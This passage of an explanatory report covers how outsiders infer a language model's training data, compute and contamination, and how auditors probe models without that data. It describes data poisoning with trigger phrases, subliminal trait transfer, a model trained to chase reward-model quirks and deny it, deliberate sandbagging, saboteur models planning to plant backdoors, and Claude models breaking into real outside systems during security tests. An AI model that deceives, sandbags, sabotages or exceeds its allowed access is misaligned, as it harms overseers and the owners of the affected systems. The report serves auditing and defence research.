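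Mansour and Heckel hypothesize that DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes prompts. They showed that such training can make a model harder to distinguish from GPT-4o. After they trained a small Qwen model on 30,000 of these answers, accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 97% to 80%. DeepSeek has acknowledged general exposure to OpenAI's text on the web, but the dependence on one set of prompts fits fine-tuning better. Still, both companies could have trained on similar public answers to those prompts, so the evidence is a reason to ask DeepSeek about its data but falls well short of proof.

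### Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning

When a developer releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version, outsiders can subtract one set of weights from the other. The difference shows the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, search a large public collection for texts that would move it the same way. Each text x gets the score

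g(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀),

where θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights before and after fine-tuning and g(x) is the change that a training step on x would make. The score is high when the two point in the same direction. Simply taking the texts with the highest scores works badly, because they are nearly all alike. Morris and colleagues instead build the set one text at a time, so that the changes add up to the right direction. To save computation, they use only the last layer of the network and compress the results.

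In the tests, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 10,000 examples, then pretended not to have the data. They chose 1,000 texts from a public pool, used the fine-tuned model to label them where the task needed labels, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on this new dataset. Perplexity in the table is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Task | Random texts | Selected texts | Original data |
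|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (accuracy) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories (accuracy) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (accuracy) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Predicting short passages (perplexity) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The selected texts recovered most of the benefit of the original data for news topics and short passages, but less than half for the other two tasks. Even where the method worked well, it did not recover the data itself. On the short passages, training on the selected texts produced a better model, but the texts were no closer in vocabulary to the original than random ones, and they differed from random texts by less than 0.2% on a measure of closeness in meaning. The method gets closer to the original data only if the pool contains some of it, and it did better as the team added more.

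The method requires the starting weights, so it suits fine-tuning but not pretraining, which begins from random weights that developers rarely publish. DeepSeek released both R1 and the V3 base model it started from, so an outsider can compute the difference between their weights. That difference combines the effects of fine-tuning and two rounds of reinforcement learning, and nobody has shown that this method can separate them.

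### Testing for a single text

An author or publisher usually cares less about a model's overall data mixture than about whether it includes a particular book. Membership inference means testing whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest test uses the loss, since a model should predict text it was trained on more confidently than other text. But a nursery rhyme has a low loss and a page of chemical names a high one, whether or not the model was trained on them. In 2023, Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed an improved test that uses only the least likely tokens in a text. They reasoned that a text outside the training data nearly always contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, while a text in the training data contains fewer.

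Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such tests by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member (a text from the training data) scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Shi and colleagues' method averaged about 0.72 on their own benchmark. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues ran a larger evaluation on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data is public. The leading tests barely beat guessing in most settings, generally with an AUC below 0.6. Hayase and colleagues cite this result and note that the tests do especially badly when developers have removed duplicates from the training data, which most now do.

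An AUC of 0.6 is too low to reliably identify which texts were in the training data. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff halfway between the two averages misclassifies 43% of texts. A stricter cutoff that wrongly flags only 1% of non-members catches about 2.5% of members. If one in ten of the tested texts were in the training data, nearly four in five of the texts flagged by the stricter cutoff would be false positives.

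The gap between 0.72 and results near 0.5 comes largely from how researchers chose the test texts. To ensure that the non-members were absent from the training data, Shi and colleagues used Wikipedia pages about events after the start of 2023, when the models had already finished training. Their members were pages from before 2017. A model will assign lower probability to a page about a 2023 election because its training data doesn't cover the candidates, and this would be true even if it had never seen any of the older pages in the test. The score therefore partly reflected the pages' dates rather than whether the model had trained on them.

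Duan and colleagues avoided the problem by using texts that the corpus's creators had set aside at random before training, so that members and non-members came from the same period and sources. Most of the signal disappeared. They attribute the remaining difficulty to the size of the corpora, since training once on a text among hundreds of billions of tokens hardly changes a model, and to overlap, since a "new" article often repeats sentences from old ones. Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr made the same point later that year with classifiers that didn't use the model but still beat the published tests on most of the benchmarks then in use. Mansour and Heckel's results make this unsurprising. If a small classifier can separate C4 from FineWeb with 88% accuracy, almost any two collections will differ in ways that someone could mistake for membership.

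### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a collection of texts, such as everything one newspaper published in a year. Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed it for language models in 2024 because many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose texts in the training data score on average 0.1 standard deviations higher on a membership test than other texts. That difference barely helps classify a single text (AUC of about 0.53). But with two groups of 2,000 texts, chance alone would typically make the averages differ by about √(2/2,000) = 0.032 standard deviations, less than a third of the 0.1 gap.

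Maini and colleagues combine several membership scores, use part of the data to learn which scores are informative, and run a statistical test on the remaining data. On a public corpus randomly split into training and held-out parts, the method distinguished the two parts for every source they tried, with no false positives, at a 10% significance level.

The method needs a second group of texts that the model certainly never saw and that otherwise resemble the first. The random split provided this, but real claimants seldom have anything like it. A novelist could compare published chapters with unpublished drafts, but the drafts would differ because nobody had edited them. A newspaper could use articles it wrote but never printed, if it has enough of them. Any systematic difference between the groups can produce a convincing false result, and a larger collection makes this worse because the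 test will then detect even trivial differences.

### Memorised text

The strongest evidence that a model was trained on a text is that the model can reproduce it. On unfamiliar prose, a model might have an average loss of around 2 nats per token. The probability that it would write one particular 50-token continuation by chance is then about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A model that continues an obscure passage word for word for 50 tokens was almost certainly trained on a copy of it.

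This reasoning fails for formulaic text such as software licences, and for anything that the prompt or a search tool supplied. It also shows only that some copy of the text was in the data. A famous paragraph from a novel may have come from a review or a collection of quotations. Long passages from many parts of the book are better evidence that the whole book was in the data.

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text from GPT-2, picked out 1,800 suspicious passages, and confirmed that 604 of them were in the training data, including some that came from a single document. Other researchers later found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised parts of many copyrighted books. Hayase and colleagues note that this is consistent with their estimate that books made up 7% of the training data for the tokenizer the two models share. Agreement between two unrelated methods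 is more convincing than either result alone, though neither method measures how much book text the models themselves were trained on.

A model's failure to reproduce a text is only weak evidence that the text was not in its training data. Models mostly memorise passages that occur many times, and larger models memorise more. In a later study, Carlini and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1% of its corpus in a form they could recover. If the chance of recovering any one text in the corpus is 1%, someone who starts with a 50% probability that a text was in the data should lower it to 49.7% after failing to recover the text. Developers also train many released chat models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, so a refusal is no evidence either way.

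### Why many corpora fit the same evidence

No method could recover a modern training corpus from a model's weights, because the weights are too small to hold it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights take up roughly 150 gigabytes. If each of its 32 trillion training tokens carried two bits of information that the preceding text didn't imply, the corpus would contain 8 terabytes of information, more than 50 times the size of the weights. There are therefore far more possible corpora than possible sets of weights, so training must discard most of the detail.

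Different corpora can also produce models that are hard to tell apart by their behaviour. Mansour and Heckel trained the same small network on each of seven public web corpora. On text from C4, the models trained on FineWeb and RefinedWeb both had a perplexity of 34.2. On Wikipedia articles, all seven models had perplexities between 44.6 and 49.0. But on text from the DataComp-LM corpus, the model trained on that corpus had a perplexity of 32.3, while the others had at least 45. An outsider with the right test text can therefore rule out some candidates, but the real corpus may not be among those collected for comparison.

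The evidence is thus much more useful for ruling out candidate corpora than for identifying the one that was used. An outsider might establish that a corpus contained almost no Chinese, that about a fifth of it was code and that it included certain books. Two corpora could fit that description and still share few web pages. The description may be enough for a team assembling a substitute corpus, since knowing the mixture to within a few percentage points saves many experiments. It is almost no help in determining whether a particular exam question was in the data.

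### Estimating compute from outside

Outsiders can estimate the training computation of many open models quite well, because the developers publish both the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. If the token count is missing, as it is for Mistral 7B, the estimate depends on a guess at that number. Anything from 1 to 8 trillion tokens would be plausible for a model of that kind, which gives a range from 4 × 10²² to 3 × 10²³ operations.

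Testing a released model does little to narrow the estimate of how much text it was trained on. Under the scaling law from the Chinchilla study, doubling the training text from 10 to 20 trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss by only about 0.017, and a slightly cleaner corpus could easily have the same effect.

For closed models, outsiders usually know neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens. They may guess the number of active parameters, N, from the price and speed of the service, and then estimate the token count by assuming some number of tokens per parameter, r. The estimate of training compute is then 6 × N × rN = 6rN². If the guess for N is double its true value, the compute estimate is four times too high. If r is also double its true value, the estimate is eight times too high.

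Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the training compute for the company's Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. In response, Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess about the Claude Opus 4 models in a comment on the LessWrong forum, under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

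| Guess | Active parameters | Tokens per parameter | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Anthropic's statement | 650 billion | 120 | 78 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| After | 450 billion | 60 | 27 trillion | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The model's estimated size fell by less than a third, but its estimated training compute fell by three quarters. Squaring the change in size accounts for a factor of 2.1, and the lower token ratio accounts for another factor of 2. Nesov's hardware-based estimate fell by a similar amount because Nesov now assumed 25,000 chips' worth of computing instead of 50,000, and 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed of the 8-bit arithmetic assumed before. To reconcile a smaller model with the same prices, Nesov also had to assume that Anthropic's chips run less efficiently when serving customers. These assumptions were all reasonable, but nobody outside Anthropic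 could check them.

Nesov chose the revised figures to fit the new limit, so they don't independently confirm it. Because Anthropic gave no figure for any single model, outsiders still can't tell how far off the estimates were. The word "most" also allows for its largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations, as Nesov points out.

Errors of this size can matter for regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic backed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law SB 53, and has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. Nesov's two guesses for the same models fall on opposite sides of 10²⁶, but both are well above 10²⁵.

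## What an auditor can establish without the training data

An audit is an outside check of a specific claim about a model, such as a benchmark score, the absence of a planted instruction or a low rate of deceptive answers. Unlike a team trying to reproduce the model, an auditor wants to know what that model does, and sometimes why, rather than how to make a similar one. An auditor who has the weights can measure the model's behaviour directly, without rebuilding it.

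A rebuilt model could mislead an auditor. *PolyPythias* found that two runs of the same recipe often give different answers. A copy trained on substitute data would probably differ more. If a fault in the original came from a badly written private grader or a few odd documents, the copy would most likely lack it, and might have other faults of its own.

Rebuilding a model helps auditors test their methods. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replica of a model that some of them had helped train to pursue a secret aim. Auditors can practise on the replica and then check their findings against the known aim.

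An audit also needs a claim precise enough to be proved wrong. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. An auditor can check a score on a named test, but usually can't check a claim as vague as "the risk is low".

### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can establish |
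|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts and read the answers | Scores on tests; how often the model errs, refuses or misbehaves on chosen inputs |
| Weights | Also study the model's internal calculations and train it further | Whether it has abilities or habits that ordinary prompts don't bring out; how easily users can remove its safeguards |
| Training data | Search and count the text | Whether an exam question or a book was in the corpus; what the developer filtered out |
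| Training records | Read the logs, graders, intermediate models and attempts from training | What the developer rewarded; which model wrote the synthetic text; whether anything went wrong along the way |

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the release of DeepSeek-R1's weights made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. They also describe conflicting results on filtering pretraining data. Several teams that removed dangerous material found that their models knew much less about biological weapons and related subjects, but another team found that filtering did not work for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. An auditor can measure what each model knows, but comparing the filters is difficult because model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed.

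Other questions concern events during training or testing, which may leave no trace in the final weights. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. An outsider with only the weights could have tested whether a model would break into a system this way, but could not have determined whether it had already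 done so.

### Whether leaked questions inflated a score

If exam questions were in a model's training data, its score on that exam may overstate its ability. A developer can check by searching the training data for the questions. But no developer in Islam and Zaman's audit fully reported the result, and no open-weight entry met the requirement to give outsiders access to the data.

An auditor without the corpus can show the model the first part of a question and see whether it writes the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the starting point for most of the R1 replications. In one example, they gave Qwen2.5-7B the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model correctly completed the question, which was about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different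 question.

The table shows how often each model completed a question word for word after seeing the first 60% of it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (US contest) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5 completed the text of 273 of the 500 questions, while Llama completed 19. Qwen2.5 also answered 53.6% of the questions correctly from the partial text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Mathematical skill doesn't help much when the end of a question is missing, so these results are strong evidence that many of the questions were in Qwen2.5's training data.

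Wu and colleagues also used contamination to explain why, as other researchers had found, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's MATH-500 scores even when it rewarded answers at random. To test the model on questions it could not have seen, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step ones. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers to MATH-500, and that its general strength in mathematics could not explain the effect.

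The experiment does not fully support this conclusion. The generated problems are new, but unlike contest questions, they are long calculations with answers such as 8586.00036544592. Qwen could be good at contest questions and bad at these calculations without having memorised anything. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) makes the related objection that a model can do very well on a task without having seen the test, and reports combinations of model and task where this seems to be so.

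The mechanism Wu and colleagues propose also fits both explanations. GRPO's clip limits how fast most tokens can gain probability, but it doesn't limit tokens that are already very likely. Random rewards therefore tend to reinforce whatever the model was already likely to produce, which could be a memorized answer or a sound method.

Newer contest questions make a fairer comparison than arithmetic. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that training with spurious rewards barely helped Qwen on LiveMathBench, which supports the contamination explanation. It also reports the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo.

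### How far to trust the completion test

Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often the completion test is wrong in either direction. Anand ran it on seven open-weight models and counted both exact and near matches. On MATH-500 questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced a match 5.5% of the time when at least 25 words were missing and 31.5% of the time when eight or fewer were missing. Short endings are often predictable because the last few words may only restate a quantity the question has already defined.

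Anand also tested the models on 60 questions from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, most of which the models could not have seen. When shown 80% of a question, the models wrote the exact ending 8.6% of the time, because many AIME questions end with a short request such as "Find m+n". When shown 60%, they never did in 420 attempts. Wu and colleagues' main result relied on exact matches at 60%, so false positives can't plausibly explain it.

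Anand then excluded every question if models from other families also came close to guessing its ending, because such endings might be predictable without having been memorised. This left 11.4% of MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 5.8% for a smaller Qwen2.5 model, but no more than 1.6% for any of the other five models. Two of those five were Qwen3 models, which seems to conflict with the result for Qwen3-8B. However, both were smaller than Qwen3-8B, and larger models tend to memorise more.

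The test also misses contamination. DeepSeek made one of its small R1 models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that completed 54.6% of MATH-500. The fine-tuned version completed only 2.6%. It may still benefit from starting with weights that evidently contained the questions, but it no longer reproduces the questions themselves. A developer could get the same effect without intending to hide anything. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, especially if the model has had a lot of post-training.

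An auditor who has the training data can search it for test questions directly. Anand searched OLMo 2's public corpus for a 15-word run from the middle of each MATH-500 question and found matches for 183 of the 346 questions long enough to test (53%). For 25-word runs, which hardly ever match by chance, the search found matches for 77 of 219. Anand also ran the completion test on OLMo 2's successor, Olmo 3, and compared the results with a search of public web text. The test flagged one of the 28 questions that appeared in the web text and 16 of the 163 that appeared in neither that text nor OLMo 2's corpus. This comparison is rough because Olmo 3's own corpus has no search index, but the test did not pick out the questions most likely to have been in the training data.

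Even a perfect search would not show how many points the leaked questions added, because the model might have solved most of them anyway. An auditor can estimate this by writing new questions of the same style and difficulty and comparing the model's scores on the two sets, which requires only the ability to query the model. Matching the difficulty is hard, and a small set of new questions leaves a wide margin of error.

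### Behaviour planted through the data

Someone who can add text to a training corpus may be able to give the model a secret response to a trigger. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much text this takes. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included poisoned documents, each with some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size tested write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, but 100 did not work reliably.

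The number of poisoned documents an attacker needed hardly depended on model size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 poisoned documents made up only about 0.00016% of its training tokens. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the corpus, which gets harder as the corpus grows.

Such an attack is hard to find even with access to the data. If 250 documents in a corpus of 10 billion are poisoned, a random sample of a million has about a 2.5% chance of including one. Searching the whole corpus works much better, but only if the auditor knows roughly what to search for. Poisoned documents that contain gibberish are easy to spot, but an attacker who wanted a model to write insecure code on command could use documents that look like ordinary programming advice. Querying the model also depends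 on knowing what to look for, because the model behaves normally until a prompt contains the trigger.

The result from Souly and colleagues means that an auditor should not treat the size of a corpus as protection. But they planted a harmless response in fairly small models, so their result doesn't establish that 250 documents could plant a dangerous behaviour in a model with a trillion parameters, or that the behaviour would survive extensive post-training.

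A model can also pick up a trait from data that contains nothing suspicious. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a model in its prompt that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Models fine-tuned on numbers from a model trained to misbehave also picked up some of its misbehaviour, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

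The transfer largely stopped working when the two models came from different base models, so the trait cannot lie in the meaning of the numbers. Cloud and colleagues also showed mathematically that if two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the first model's output cannot move the second further from the first, whatever the output is about. Developers often train models that share starting weights on one another's output. DeepSeek trained V4 to imitate several specialist models, presumably all built on the same base, so a quirk in one specialist might carry over to V4 through text that looks fine.

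An auditor with the complete dataset would see only lists of numbers. The training records would show which model generated them, which is the useful information. An auditor who could only query the model could find the model's preference for owls with a single question, but would have to think of asking about animals.

### Looking for a hidden aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Samuel Marks and colleagues in March 2025, is the best-known test of whether auditors can discover a model's aims. To give a model a secret aim, the researchers first trained it on invented research articles claiming that reward models, which grade answers during training, had 52 odd preferences, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on many of these preferences and to deny doing so. The model also exploited preferences it had encountered only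 in the articles, which suggests it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its weights and training data identified the aim, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, where the invented articles revealed the aim. They also used prompts that got around the model's denials, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can often label.

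The result is good evidence that more access helps, but it doesn't show how much the data and the weights each contributed, because every team that succeeded had both and the team that failed had neither. Since only one team had neither, its failure could also reflect its skill or luck. A better design would give several teams only the weights and several others only the data. The teams with only the weights would be in the same position as anyone who audits DeepSeek-V4 or Qwen today.

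The way the researchers planted the aim probably also favoured the teams with data, because the training text described the aim in plain words. If a model picks up an aim during reinforcement learning, by finding out what its graders reward, there may be no document that mentions it, and an auditor would need the graders and the model's attempts.

### Tests of auditing without the data

There is a good case for auditors spending their time on the model rather than its corpus. Reading V4-Flash's 32 trillion training tokens nonstop at 250 words a minute would take well over 100,000 years. Programs can search faster, but auditors have to specify what to search for, and many faults presumably result from combinations of many documents that are harmless individually. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express what looks like emotional distress after several exchanges with a user. Researchers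 discovered this by talking to the model, and probably no one would have predicted it from the training text.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested such an approach in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two that they had not trained to do this. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models. Bowman, who normally reviews such results before Anthropic releases a model, then had two hours to go through them and classified all five models correctly. The final estimated chance of sabotage was above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two.

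Working alone, the agent caught only one of the three saboteurs. It flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but its averages and summary obscured them because all five models often misbehaved in other ways. The test was also fairly easy, because Bowman knew what kind of fault to look for and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide it.

One of the saboteurs also produced a possible natural case of subliminal learning. The researchers trained it on examples from a model with secret instructions to sabotage Anthropic, after removing the instructions and the private reasoning. When they gave the trained model the opening words "The next time I'm deployed," it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Some training examples showed open sabotage, so the model may have learned from those instead.

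*AuditBench* (2026) is a broader test, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or inventing citations, which the models do not disclose when asked. It compares tools that only send prompts with tools that examine the model's internals. An automated investigator did best with the prompting tools, although the others sometimes helped. This is some evidence that queries can reveal more than the one team's failure in Marks and colleagues' game suggests.

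A model that deliberately hides an ability is harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which did badly on purpose under certain conditions. A second team tried prompts, internal measurements and further training, but could not reliably tell which models were underperforming deliberately. Training a model on a single correct example brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't hiding anything, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had hidden an ability.

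Further training may reveal a model's habits better than its abilities. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has that behaviour in hidden form. They trained five small models to misbehave only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the answer. One, for instance, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten standard ways of provoking a model, with 100 answers each, did not distinguish these models from normal ones.

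The team then fine-tuned every model on 450 examples of the bad behaviour without the trigger, but let training change only a random 5% of the parameters. In all five cases, the model with the hidden behaviour learned it more strongly than its normal counterpart. The restriction matters because a model will learn almost any behaviour if training can change all its parameters, and will learn nothing if training can change too few.

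The method also worked on a model with no planted behaviors. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it hasn't run. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of this and, separately, on examples of two behaviors the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. With 5% of the adjustable parameters, the model reached 64% of the score from unrestricted training for the false claims about code and 0% for the other two behaviors.

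An auditor can do this without the training data or the trigger, but has to guess the behaviour and needs something to compare the result with. The guess doesn't have to be exact, as the method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on using examples that were only related to the planted behaviour. However, the researchers had picked those seven partly because the behaviour already showed clearly, and they have not compared the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) instead trains a model to report its own objectives, which also doesn't require having the training data or inspecting the model's internals.

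In all these tests, researchers had planted the fault or already found it, so the success rates measure how often an auditor finds a fault of a familiar kind. They do not directly apply to a developer's much broader claim that a model has no serious hidden faults.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic made a claim of that broader kind in August 2026, arguing that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. In October, METR published an assessment of the argument, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

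METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mostly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

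Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted parts of it, but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. METR therefore did not examine the training data, weights, graders or original transcripts for this review, so the review is not evidence that the training data in particular would have made the difference. Better tests and more transcripts would address METR's doubts about detection and monitoring more directly than the pretraining corpus would.

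Part of Anthropic's argument does depend on how it trained the models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons why severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. One is that the training processes are "somewhat" unlikely to have produced it, which an outsider could check only with records of the tasks, the graders and what they rewarded. Another is that Anthropic's own tests of the models make such misalignment "unlikely", and an outsider with access to the models could repeat those tests. This wording suggests that Anthropic draws more confidence from the tests than from what it knows about the training. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, as METR thinks, both kinds of evidence will matter more as models improve.

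METR had much more access for its next review, which covered a different part of the same report. For the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied the private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR disagreed more sharply than in the previous review, but the extra access may not be the reason, because the two reviews dealt with different questions.

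Access to confidential evidence did not remove all of METR's uncertainty. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can see METR's main conclusions but cannot check most of the reasoning behind them.

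## Why developers withhold data, and what they can disclose instead

Developers have privacy, legal and safety reasons for withholding data as well as competitive ones, as Microsoft's explanation for withholding its list of datasets suggests. Contracts and hosting costs can also make release difficult. Several of these are good reasons not to put a corpus online, but most are much weaker reasons not to publish a table of its contents or let one auditor search it.

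### How well the reasons hold up

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has made the most explicit case for competitive value. In a lawsuit against California in December 2025, it called its training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The DataComp-LM and Yandex experiments showed how much better data can raise scores, so such data are worth protecting. A competitor with the finished corpus could skip the experiments that produced it.

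A coarse summary reveals much less. Microsoft published the shares of seven kinds of text, and nobody could rebuild its corpus from those. Competitors can estimate the languages in a corpus from the tokenizer, so a developer that has released its tokenizer may lose little by stating the languages. Developers could publish the rest after a few years, although old data can stay valuable. DeepSeek, for example, built V4's corpus by extending V3's.

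Publishing a corpus distributes copies of everything in it, which could infringe copyright even where training on the same text did not. Publishing only a list of sources avoids this problem, but authors can use the list to work out whom to sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, although the judge had ruled that the training itself was fair use. The law is still unsettled. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that thirteen authors who lost a similar case against Meta asked to appeal because judges had already ruled differently on the question.

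The fear of lawsuits is a poor argument for letting companies keep their sources secret, even if their lawyers may reasonably advise silence. Authors cannot enforce their rights if they don't know who used their work. Secrecy also protects a company only until a court orders it to disclose its sources. In one case, Meta identified just nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

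Privacy is a strong reason not to publish training data. In its model card for V4, DeepSeek (2026) acknowledges that public web pages and licensed data may incidentally contain personal information despite its filters. A downloadable corpus would preserve public pages that people have since deleted. Publishing users' conversations with a chatbot would expose text that was never public. Developers can instead disclose what share of the data these conversations make up, such as 2%, without exposing anyone.

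Licence terms can forbid developers to publish some of the text. For example, a news publisher that sells access to its archive is unlikely to let the buyer give it away. These terms don't prevent developers from releasing the rest of their data, as NVIDIA's partial release shows. Contracts can also forbid a developer to name the supplier or show the text to an auditor. Developers could negotiate an exception for audits in new contracts, but would need the supplier's permission under existing ones.

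One argument for withholding training data is that publishing it could enable two kinds of misuse. Some text, such as detailed work on dangerous pathogens, could help someone train a harmful model. An attacker who knew which sites a developer collects from and what its filters accept could also plant documents more easily. Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 planted documents to change a small model's behaviour. A developer can address the first risk by withholding only the dangerous text. The second risk is also a reason to withhold filtering code and detailed source lists, but hardly a reason to withhold the broad proportions of the data mix.

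Secrecy also makes safety harder to verify. CAIDP, a policy organisation that supports disclosure, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against models helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed it.

Hosting costs are the weakest reason for withholding training data. At four bytes per token, V4-Flash's 32 trillion training tokens would take up 128 terabytes. Storing them in the cloud at 2 cents per gigabyte a month would cost about $31,000 a year. Each full download would cost $6,400 at 5 cents per gigabyte, which the downloader could pay. By comparison, V4-Flash's pretraining may have taken 2 million chip-hours, which would cost $4 million at $2 an hour. A large company could afford the storage, though a small university group might struggle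 to.

| Reason | Against publishing the corpus | Against a mixture table | Against one auditor's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive value | Strong | Moderate if the table is detailed | Weak if the auditor keeps the results confidential |
| Copyright | Strong | Weak unless it names sources | Moderate, since a court might demand the findings |
| Privacy | Strong | Almost none | Weak under supervision |
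| Licence terms | Decisive for licensed text | Weak unless the contract is secret | Depends on the contract |
| Misuse | Strong for some text | Almost none | Weak |
| Hosting cost | Weak | None | Weak |

### What partial disclosure can answer

A developer that won't publish its corpus can still disclose a lot about it. The best form of disclosure depends on the question.

| Disclosure | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
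|---|---|---|
| Source list | Where could the text have come from? | How much of each source the developer kept |
| Mixture table | How much of the training was code, or Swahili? | Which documents the model saw |
| Filtering code | Would this page have passed? | Whether the developer ever collected the page |
| Overlap report | Were these exam questions in the data? | Other exams and reworded questions |
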